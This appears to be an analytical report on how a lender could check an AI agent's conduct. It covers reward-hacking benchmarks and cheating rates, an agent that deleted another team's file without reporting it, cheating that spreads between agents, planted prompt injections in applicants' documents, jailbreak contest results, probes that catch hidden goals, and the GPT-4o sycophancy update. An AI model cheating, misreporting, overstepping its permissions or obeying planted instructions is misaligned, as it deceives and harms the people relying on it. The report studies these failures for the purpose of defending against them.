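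F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model with 65% precision and 65% recall would miss about a third of the cheats, and about a third of its alarms would be false. Researchers inserted the cheats into 128 of the logs, so the score might be different for cheats that agents came up with on their own. A lender's logs are probably shorter and easier to check, but it would be unwise to rely on a model to read them all.

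### Meeting the target without doing the job

If the lender gives its agent a target of 50 completed files a day, the agent could meet it by marking unfinished applications as withdrawn. The agent is allowed to close files, so the monitor would not block this. The lender could add a rule that a file counts as withdrawn only if the applicant asked to withdraw, and a monitor could enforce that rule exactly. But the agent might then meet the target by assessing files carelessly. To detect every careless assessment, a monitor would have to be able to assess the files itself.

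The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores varied widely across the 20 models tested. The table combines scores from the tracker and from Faisal.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
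|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal explains that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. A narrower permission, such as one to delete only files the agent's own team had created, could have saved that file.

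There were too few repeats to rank the leading models reliably. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether each scenario is fair. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

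### Does training explain the spread?

All the models faced the same scenarios, so most of the difference must come from the models, which differ in size, ability and what their developers rewarded. Google's rate fell from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic's fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The developers may have trained the newer models to cheat less, but a more capable model also has less need to cheat and may be better at noticing a test.

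Anthropic warns in its own research on agents that a difference between two models may exist partly because researchers haven't found the version of a test that would make the better-looking one fail.

Other tests support that warning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or guessing the answer from nearby data. Across 13 models, the rate of taking these shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. Yet MIRI cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from the same company, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a set of software tasks.

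The same model can cheat at very different rates in different settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen only an empty record.

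The cheat still spread after an AI reviewer had rejected an instance of it, and 34% of the agents cheated. A lender with several agents should therefore make two changes to the system around the model: delete rejected work from any record the agents share, and avoid telling them that passing a particular check is all that counts.

Training probably explains much of the spread in Gray Swan's scores, but we can't tell how much from the scores. Anthropic's August 2026 research is more direct evidence of training's effect. As Faisal describes it, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

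### Training the agent's conduct

A developer can train an agent to rank its instructions. The usual order is the developer's rules, the deployer's standing instructions, the user's requests, and last, text from documents and tools. In the training examples, two of these conflict. For example, a lender that deploys the agent might forbid it to promise approval, and an applicant might ask for such a promise. The model is rewarded for following the lender. When the lender's instructions don't cover a case, the ranking doesn't help, and the model has to work out what the lender would want.

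An applicant could hide a sentence in a bank statement instructing the agent to mark the income as verified. The lender can guard against this outside the model by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. One copy of the model, without any tools, reads the statement and is allowed to return only amounts and dates. The agent that can act receives those, not the hidden sentence, although the first copy could still return a false amount. This separation is harder to maintain when the agent has to answer an applicant's emails, because it needs to understand free text. Amer and colleagues point out that people use language models partly because the models respond to unfamiliar instructions and arguments.

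Training has to cover the remaining cases. The developer plants commands in documents and rewards the model for finishing the original task without obeying them. Gray Swan's public contests, in which people try to break models' safeguards, roughly show how well current models resist attack in general. In a 2025 contest with the British institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about 3.4%. In a November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two contests don't show a trend because the attacks and models had changed.

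Even a 0.3% success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success passes 50% on the sixth attempt when each has an 11.4% chance of success, and after about 230 attempts when each has a 0.3% chance. The lender therefore still needs limits on what a hijacked agent could do. The models that best resist attack also aren't always the most honest about the task. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against instructions hidden in documents.

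To train an agent to report honestly, the developer needs to score its report as well as the finished task. If training scores only the finished task, an agent that admits it couldn't verify a payslip may score lower than one that falsely claims it did. The developer can score the report by comparing it with what the agent did, so that the agent loses reward for hiding a failure but not for admitting one. This requires tasks in which the developer can reliably detect cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds such tasks by planting shortcuts that a program can detect an agent taking. Efroni designed the tasks for measurement, and also uses them to test whether a warning in the prompt prevents shortcuts that the warning doesn't mention.

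Developers would also have to test trained agents on unfamiliar tasks, since training on cases close to a test may improve only the score. The lender can't do any of this training on a hosted model, but it can choose which model to buy. If the tracker's scores carry over roughly to loan files, replacing Grok 4.7 with GPT-6.2 Astra would prevent more cheating than any rule the lender could add to its gateway. The lender could check whether they do by giving both models the same 200 old applications, some with payslips missing, and counting how often each model reports the missing payslips.

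## What would deeper access solve without retraining?

Deeper access would almost completely solve one of the lender's four problems, because nobody else can change a model that the lender runs on its own machines. It would also make it easier to check explanations, monitor an agent and look for hidden dispositions. But even with the weights, the lender couldn't get a complete list of reasons for a refusal or show that the model has no bad tendencies.

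### Detectors that read activations

A text filter reads the prompt and the reply. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations in between. Khatri and colleagues, who used one to pick out harmful prompts sent to Llama 3.1 8B, trained it in four steps:

1. They took prompts from public datasets that label each one harmful or harmless.
2. They ran each prompt through Llama without changing its weights, and saved the final layer's 4,096 activations at the last token. By that point the activations reflect the whole prompt.
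3. They trained a network with 12.6 million weights, 0.16% as many as Llama has, to predict the label from the activations.
4. They tested the network on prompts they had kept out of training.

A separate guard model has to process the text again, which takes time. If a prompt filter takes P milliseconds, the model M, a reply filter R and each of two network trips N, then

delay with a guard model = P + M + R + 2N.

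The probe runs alongside the model, so the total delay is whichever of their two times is longer. Khatri and colleagues' probe took less than 1 millisecond, while Llama typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to reply, so the probe added almost no delay.

Its accuracy was similar to that of much larger guard models. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on two public test sets.

| Detector | Weights | BeaverTails | AEGIS 2.0 |
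|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues' probe | 12.6 million | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 84.4 | 81.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | – | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 71.8 | 76.8 |
| BeaverDam | 7 billion | 89.9 | – |

The guard models' scores come from other papers, so the test conditions may differ. This probe works only with the Llama it was trained on, while a guard model can check text from any model. On a third test set, WildJailbreak, the probe scored 99.1, but the researchers left out the prompts that disguise a harmful request. They also didn't test the probe against anyone trying to fool it. They argue that an attacker can't access the activations, but whoever writes the prompt influences the activations and can keep rewording the prompt until the probe misses it.

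Developers already use probes on their own models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines another probe with an ordinary classifier. The system costs a fortieth as much to run as Anthropic's earlier classifier, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. A customer of a closed model can therefore benefit from probes without receiving any activations. A provider could also train a probe on examples from the lender and return its score with each reply.

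### Unfamiliar input

A probe can score almost perfectly by learning what its training data looks like. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one set of harmful requests and tested them on others. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probe was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but caught only 0.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test set. When the researchers turned harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, such as "How to make a bread" instead of "How to make a bomb", their probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions.

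More varied training data helps probes handle unfamiliar prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a probe on all but one of 17 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 0.996 on familiar datasets to 0.912 on unfamiliar ones, a far smaller loss than Wang and colleagues found. At the same rate of false alarms, the probes also caught more instructions hidden in documents and tool results than Llama Guard and other text-only tools did. A lender whose agent opens applicants' bank statements therefore has a good reason to want a probe.

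Asking the model to classify the input before reading its activations recovers part of the loss. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to do this after the user's message and read the activations there. This raised AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain came mostly from asking for a classification at all.

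How well a probe works depends heavily on its design, as Google found when it built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The table gives the share of these requests that each method missed.

| Kind of request | Simple probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
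| Buried in a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as a story by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a few harmful lines among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely change the result. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a Gemini model as the judge, and Google has used this research to put probes into Gemini. However, the selected probe missed more than 40% of the requests rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues got the best balance of cost and accuracy by sending only the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

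### Lies that the text doesn't reveal

Probes have a clearer advantage when the same words can be true from one model and false from another. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 150,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to believe was false. They then questioned eight versions of an open Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two versions denied having a particular goal, and their denials had the same form, but only one version was lying. The probe told the true denials from the false ones with an AUC of 0.995.

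The probe's AUC was above 0.9 for five of the eight versions and between 0.63 and 0.83 for the other three. However, the questioner had to name the goal, so an auditor would already have to suspect it. The probe also failed when the goal was inactive. One version steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but when a free user asked the same question, it flagged only 2% of the denials, the same as its false alarm rate. With free users, the model may not have represented the goal as its own.

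Much of this result didn't require activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. A provider that returned token probabilities for such questions would help an auditor about as much here as one that gave access to activations.

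Probes also helped detect harmful steps by agents that had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. At a false alarm rate of 1% on harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor. The text monitor couldn't read the agent's reasoning, and access to it might have narrowed the gap.

*AgentDecept* (2026) used a method that the lender could copy without the provider's help. It replayed a Gemini agent's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and used a probe to read the open model's activations. The probe's AUC for detecting runs in which the agent falsified something was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of those runs at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless turns. At that threshold, an agent that takes 10,000 harmless turns a day would set off about 100 false alarms a day.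 The open model also receives only the transcript, so the method can't recover anything else about Gemini.

### Raw reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic return at most a summary of a closed model's reasoning. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as a reason, and several of its newest models may refuse to write out their reasoning in the reply when asked. Anthropic used to share more of its models' reasoning. According to its October 2025 page *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full, and customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models could, in rare cases, ask the sales team.

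Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries in 2025. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, product manager Logan Kilpatrick calls the change "purely cosmetic" and says very few Gemini app users read the reasoning. That may be a good reason to hide the reasoning from app users, but it doesn't help a company that has to investigate a wrong decision.

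Whoever runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. Ronacher, a programmer, explains that the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models is ordinary text between special markers.

Raw reasoning would help the lender better choose which factors to test because, as Young found, influences are acknowledged far more often there than in the final answer. It wouldn't provide a reliable list of causes, since the reasoning also leaves some out. Summaries add another uncertainty because, as *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* pointed out in June 2025, no tool existed to assess how faithfully a summary reflected the full reasoning.

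Anthropic already sends customers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each reply. The lender could store that copy with the applicant's file, and Anthropic could agree to decrypt it for a court or an independent auditor if the decision is disputed. This compromise might allow review without releasing the raw reasoning more widely.

### Running an open-weight model

A lender that downloads a model's weights gets a version that no provider can alter or retire. It can hash the weight files itself, so it knows which version made each decision. It can also read the token probabilities, raw reasoning and activations, and train the model further on its own loan files.

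This makes the reruns described earlier more informative. The lender could rerun a refused file without the employment gap while keeping the model's random choices the same. That would show whether this particular refusal depended on the gap, which repeated runs on a hosted model can't show. If the model decides without reasoning first, one run also gives the exact probability of a refusal, so the lender wouldn't need thousands of runs to measure a small effect.

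The lender could also alter the activations directly. A probe might find that they contain information about an applicant's religion, but that wouldn't show that religion affected the decision. To test that, the lender would have to remove the information from the activations and see whether the decision changes. The edit might disturb other information too, so the result would be evidence but not conclusive.

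The costs depend on the model's size. The largest Qwen model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested has 397 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it needs 397 gigabytes of memory, or at least five processors with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the memory for customers' requests. At two bytes per weight, it needs ten processors. An 8-billion-weight model fits on one. The lender pays for this hardware even when no applications come in. The lender also needs staff to keep the system running, fix security flaws and maintain the filters that a provider would otherwise supply.

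The best open-weight models are also less capable than the best closed ones, and they may be less honest about their work. In Gray Swan's tests, the four open-weight models cheated far more often than the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. The lender could get a model that never changes but does the job worse.

Having the weights doesn't give the lender the model's training history or any assurance about its dispositions. Some popular open-weight models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, as Hollinsworth and colleagues confirmed when they used these falsehoods to test their probes. Anyone could download those models, but somebody still had to ask the right questions to find the falsehoods. The lender might train its copy to behave better, but it would then have a new model to test.

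### What auditors could do with more access

The lender could instead leave the closed model where it is and rely on an auditor with deeper access. Casper and colleagues argue that text-only audits aren't rigorous enough. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and can't test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

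An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model towards a bad answer, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model briefly to see whether forbidden abilities return. Casper and colleagues suggest that internal evidence could sometimes show that a problem is absent. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to flatter users according to their politics. The argument is sound, but few models would pass this test, because a capable model will usually represent a fact the user has just stated.

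An auditor worried about poisoned data needs the training records as well. Auditors also need methods that make good use of deeper access, since tools for reading a model's internals often did no better than text-based ones in *AuditBench*.

Developers have reasons to resist deeper access. Leaked weights would expose trade secrets and could help criminals. Training records may contain personal data. An audit might also uncover faults that damage the developer's reputation or expose it to liability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that deeper access carries more risk.

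Casper and colleagues answer the security objection with safeguards from other industries. The developer could let auditors run tests remotely without copying the weights, or have them write tests on a mock model and then run them on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Some combinations of internal results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so remote access needs care. The safeguards also wouldn't reassure a developer that mainly fears what the auditor will find.

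Some outsiders now get deeper access, although the arrangement that lets evaluators read activations and retrain the model is still experimental. METR's review of OpenAI's agent monitoring examined the systems around the model and found gaps that nobody could have discovered by sending prompts. But developers still decide who gets access, and a lender can't demand an audit of the model it uses.

The table shows what each level of access would add to ordinary text access. The last column covers only the agent actions that a gateway misses.

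| Access | Faithful explanation | No hidden disposition | Stable behaviour | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Not enough: tests factors one suspects | Not enough: covers only the conditions tested | Not enough: detects larger changes | Not enough: some cheating shows in logs |
| Token probabilities | Not enough: measures small effects cheaply | Not enough: exposes some false denials | Not enough: detects very small changes | Not enough: little extra help |
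| Raw reasoning | Not enough: suggests factors to test | Not enough: may omit the real motive | Not enough: little extra help | Not enough: reveals some intentions |
| Internal activations | Not enough: show what the model represents | Not enough: expose some lies about goals one suspects | Not enough: little extra help | Not enough: catch more hidden side tasks |
| Weights, run by the lender | Not enough: allow exact reruns | Not enough: allow stronger tests | **Enough**, until the lender replaces the model | Not enough: allow custom probes |
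| Training records | Not enough: little extra help | Not enough: can reveal poisoned data | Not enough: little extra help | Not enough: show what training rewarded |

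## Which of these demands could change what developers train for?

The demand for better conduct by agents is the most likely to change how developers train their models. Nearly every customer that uses agents wants it, buyers can compare models on it, and outside software can supply only part of it. The lender's other demands give developers less reason to retrain. The lender can often let a scorecard make the decision, so that it doesn't need a faithful explanation from the model, and a good release policy would provide most of the stability the lender wants. The lender can't measure whether a model is free of hidden dispositions, so regulators would have to supply most of the pressure on that point.

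### Five conditions

A developer trains one model for all its customers, so a request from lenders competes with everyone else's. It is likely to change training only if five things are true:

1. Wrappers can't meet the demand at an acceptable cost.
2. Deeper access or a commitment from the provider can't meet it more cheaply than training can.
3. Buyers or regulators can measure how well a model meets it.
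4. They will pay more, switch supplier or impose a penalty because of what they measure.
5. Training can improve the result.

A customer who can meet a requirement with a wrapper has no reason to ask the developer to train for it. For example, a lender that wants to cap refunds at $500 a day can write a rule for its gateway, which works whether or not GPT-6 has learned the limit. But if a wrapper has to call the model five times for each usable answer, the customer still has reason to complain about the cost.

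The provider will also look for the cheapest response. If the model changes in June and the lender objects, the provider can keep selling the January snapshot, which takes up computing capacity but doesn't change the model for anyone else.

Without a measurement, a developer that had improved its model couldn't prove it, and a rival that hadn't could make the same claim. Developers also need the measurement for training, because reinforcement learning depends on scoring the model's answers.

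Measuring a fault achieves little if nobody acts on the result. If the lender finds that its agent falsifies one report in ten but renews the contract at the same price, the developer loses nothing. A law can put pressure on the developer even when buyers are indifferent, because a regulator can impose a fine.

Training also has to help meet these demands. Amer and colleagues proved that no developer can train a model to write every safe program and no unsafe ones, so a customer who demanded this would instead get a stricter rule or a refusal.

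These conditions apply only to pressure from customers and regulators. A developer may train for a property even when several of them are not met, because its researchers care about the property or because the developer fears bad publicity. Three earlier changes to models from OpenAI and other developers show how hard it can be to separate customer and regulatory pressure from these other motives.

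### Output in a fixed format

Software that uses a model's answers needs them in a predictable layout. The lender's program might require a record with a numeric field for income and a field for the employer's name. Programmers usually write such records in JSON, a standard text format, and list the required fields in a schema.

Until August 2024, OpenAI's customers couldn't rely on getting output in the layout they asked for. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), they had long worked around this with open-source tools, prompting and repeated requests. The older model gpt-4-0613 scored less than 40% on OpenAI's test of complex schemas. A wrapper can check the layout exactly and reject every bad record, but at that success rate it needs more than 2.5 attempts on average to get a good one. If the attempts are independent, more than a fifth of requests will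 still fail after three tries.

OpenAI used both training and an external constraint. It trained a new model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to understand complicated schemas, and that model scored 93%. OpenAI judged this too unreliable for its customers, so it also changed the software that picks each token:

1. The software converts the customer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as a valid record.
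2. After each token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the model's next token comes from those that remain.

With constrained decoding, for example, the model can't begin the income field with a letter if that field must hold a number. The new model scored 100% with this technique. The rise from under 40% to 93% probably overstates the effect of the schema training, because the newer model was also better in general.

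Customers clearly drove this change. OpenAI presents the feature as a replacement for their workarounds and credits five open-source libraries as inspiration. The demand also met most of the conditions. A program can check whether output follows the layout, and almost any business that connects a model to other software will want it to.

But the guarantee came from constraining the model's choice of each token, not from training. Willison, in *OpenAI*, a short post on the launch, notes that outside tools could already guarantee the layout of an open-weight model's output because they could control its choice of the next token. OpenAI's customers had no such control, so OpenAI had to apply the constraint for them. It also offered the constraint for tool calls on models as old as gpt-4-0613, which it had released long before the new schema training.

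The training was probably still worthwhile because, as OpenAI warns, a correctly formatted record may contain wrong values. A model that misunderstands the schema could put an applicant's monthly income in a field meant for annual income, and the format constraint would not catch the error. Customers can therefore have some effect on training even when software outside the weights guarantees the part of their demand that a program can check.

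### Hidden instructions

An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document it opens, and wrappers only partly prevent this. Buyers can compare how often such attacks succeed, and developers can train models to ignore the hidden instructions. The demand for resistance to these attacks therefore meets most of the conditions too.

Developers now report resistance to these attacks in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions that the company already had extensive tests of this kind, covering "instruction hierarchy", meaning whose instructions a model should put first. OpenAI lists these alongside tests for privacy and forbidden content, and doesn't attribute them to customer demand.

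Customers probably had some influence, because few companies would buy an agent that obeys strangers. But security researchers and the developers' own safety teams also wanted this fixed, and public contests like Gray Swan's publicized the failures. Developers will evidently work on a weakness that damages the product and that outsiders can measure. It is much less clear whether customers alone could have made them do so.

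Results published in system cards are also hard to compare, because each developer chooses which attacks to report. A model on which weak attacks succeed 1% of the time may be less secure than one on which strong attacks succeed 5% of the time. A lender choosing between two models would learn more by planting the same 100 commands in its own test documents and running both models on them.

### The flattering update

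On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model was misbehaving, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Customers' approval had helped cause the fault. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

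With invented numbers, suppose the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one, and each gets a score between 0 and 1 for quality and for approval:

| Answer | Quality | User approval | Reward from quality alone | Reward from 60% quality, 40% approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Training favours the frank answer if the reward depends only on quality, but it favours the flattering one once approval makes up 40% of the reward, although nobody has decided that flattery is good.

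OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch this, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction. It later called that the wrong decision.

It is hard to say who caused the reversal, because everything happened within a week. Pres and colleagues attribute it to users' frustration. OpenAI says it acted after watching early usage and its own internal signals. The press was also interested by 30 April, when Willison (2025) wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about it. The complaints concerned ChatGPT, a consumer product, and OpenAI doesn't mention losing any business customers over it.

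OpenAI first changed the system prompt and then went back to an old version of the model, neither of which required new training. It then changed its release process. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when users like the new model, and announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy tests could influence later training by giving OpenAI's staff a way to measure the fault and reduce it.

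This case is a reason to doubt that customer demand will improve models by itself. Thumbs-up ratings bring customers' preferences into training more directly than any contract negotiation could, and they rewarded the model for agreeing with customers. A lender's staff might create the same problem by giving higher ratings to an agent that always said a file was complete.

### Ranking the four demands

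Of these demands, better agent conduct is the most likely to change what developers train for. A gateway can enforce limits on named actions, but it can't make an agent work carefully or report honestly. Buyers can use Gray Swan's cheating scores to compare models on at least some of this conduct. The scores vary widely, and training probably explains much of the variation. The demand also has unusually broad support, since better conduct would help both a programmer whose agent deletes the wrong files and a lender whose agent invents a request for payslips. There is no good evidence that buyers switch suppliers over agent conduct. Gray Swan launched its public tracker only this month, so buyers have had little time to respond to the scores.

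Faithful explanation is the second most likely of these demands to change what developers train for, though some way behind the first. Training has improved explanations, but the gains mostly don't carry over to new kinds of influence, and buyers can check only the factors they think to test. Several European duties probably accept less than a faithful account of the model. Regulation B doesn't, but a lender can comply with it by using a scorecard to make the decision. A company that needs the model to judge a long free-text file can't switch to a scorecard so easily, but such companies would have to be numerous or valuable customers for a developer to respond to them.

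Assurance about hidden dispositions comes third. Neither wrappers nor deeper access can provide it, but buyers can't tell whether they have received it. A lender that suspects a model of favouring one insurer can test for this and, if it's right, show the developer the results and threaten to leave. But no test can show that a model has no bad dispositions at all. Developers already train against some of them, for reasons that have little to do with lenders. A regulator could increase the pressure by requiring outside tests and penalising bad results, but developers would still be responding to the dispositions that the testers had looked for.

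Stable behaviour is the demand least likely to change what developers train for, although customers care about it a great deal. A fixed snapshot, longer notice of changes and a public record of them would satisfy most of the demand, and each costs the provider less than training a different model. Training could reduce the reversals that come with a new version, but it could also preserve the old version's mistakes, and many customers would rather have the better model. Lenders are therefore more likely to get better release practices than new training objectives.

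| | Agent conduct | Faithful explanation | No hidden disposition | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What wrappers leave unmet | Honest reports and careful work | A complete list of the model's reasons | Dispositions nobody thought to test | Control over changes and retirements |
| Could access or a commitment meet it more cheaply? | Only in part | Access makes checking easier | Only in part | Mostly |
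| Can anyone measure it? | Yes, for the tasks in the tests | For factors the buyer tests | Only for named suspicions | Yes, on the buyer's own files |
| Who might pay, switch or penalise? | Most companies that use agents | Some regulated companies | Mainly regulators | Many companies, but for snapshots and notice |
| Can training improve it? | Probably | Yes, but gains transfer poorly | In part | Yes, in small models |
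| Likely effect of the demand | New training rewards | Some training, if enough buyers need it | Depends on regulators | Better release practice |

### What could weaken the pressure

A buyer may be satisfied with a wrapper that only seems good enough. The lender's compliance department needs something to show an auditor, and a dashboard with a graph for each risk may be enough, whether or not the model's explanations are true. The buyer then has no reason to press the developer to train the model differently.

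Gartner (2026) predicted in March that the need for explainability would bring investment in observability tools, which monitor a model's behaviour, to 50% of generative AI deployments by 2028, up from 15%. Gartner sells advice on this market, and its forecast is about tools built around the model. It also defines explainable AI broadly, to include describing a model's strengths and weaknesses and predicting its likely behaviour, so a company could buy everything in the forecast and still not get a faithful explanation of why a model refused a particular request.

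Gartner advises companies to record the model's reasoning steps and the source data behind each important output. The record of source data could be quite reliable, since ordinary software can log which documents the model received. The record of reasoning steps would leave out any reasoning the model didn't write down.

More monitoring might still increase the pressure on developers. A lender that reruns 500 old files every week will notice faults it would otherwise miss, and it can compare suppliers on the same files. The tools reduce pressure only if buyers assume that owning them is enough.

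Buyers may also pay for good test results without getting the property they want. If lenders choose agents by one public score, developers can raise that score by training on similar tasks without improving conduct elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues found with Claude. A developer might do this without intending to deceive anyone, because a falling failure rate looks like progress to the developer too.

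Developers find it harder to prepare an agent for a particular test when the test is private or uses the buyer's own files, but small companies may not be able to afford their own tests. A group of lenders could share the expense by keeping one set of old applications, with names removed, and replacing some of them every few months. The developer would then find it easier to improve how the agent handles loan files in general than to prepare it for each test.

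Another objection is that developers would train for these things anyway. An account by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly supports this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says that other companies almost always took more interest in a practice after a few recruits had done so, while customers or the media only "sometimes" have a similar effect. This is one executive's account of a policy that flatters Anthropic, but it suggests that competition for staff, as well as for sales, can influence a developer.

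The objection is stronger for some demands than others. A developer's researchers have their own reasons to worry about an agent that deceives people or resists shutdown. They have much less reason to care whether a model names the employment gap that led to a refusal, or whether a new version reverses 5% of one lender's decisions. Customers would have to supply most of the pressure for those demands, and they have cheaper alternatives in those cases.

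### Compliance budgets and model revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). Gartner forecast $492 million in spending on AI governance for all of 2026, or about $123 million a quarter, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. In March, Gartner also forecast that the market for generative AI models would exceed $25 billion in 2026. Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter was about two-thirds of that amount, so Gartner's estimate was either far too low or based on a narrower definition of the market.

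On these figures, compliance looks too small to influence a developer. But governance spending mostly goes to other companies, so the developer doesn't stand to lose it. What the developer could lose is the model revenue from customers who would leave. In simplified form, training for a property pays if

R × s > C + L.

R is the yearly revenue from customers who want the property, and s is the share of that revenue that would go to a rival if the model lacked it. C is the yearly cost of the training, and L is the revenue lost if the change makes the model less attractive to other customers.

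At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year. If customers who need faithful explanations bring in 2% of that, or $1.36 billion, and a tenth of this revenue would otherwise go elsewhere, Anthropic could keep $136 million a year by training for faithful explanations. That might pay for a substantial project. But if the training made the model slightly worse at other work, and Anthropic lost 0.2% of its remaining revenue as a result, the loss would be about $133 million, almost as much as the gain.

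The 2%, the tenth and the 0.2% are guesses, and revenue isn't profit. The calculation still shows why a small group of buyers has the most influence when other customers want the same thing or at least don't mind it. Most people who use agents want honest reports, so L should be small for agent conduct, though it may not be zero, because an agent that reports every unfinished step can look less capable than one that doesn't. For stability, L could be large if keeping a model closer to its predecessor slowed its improvement.

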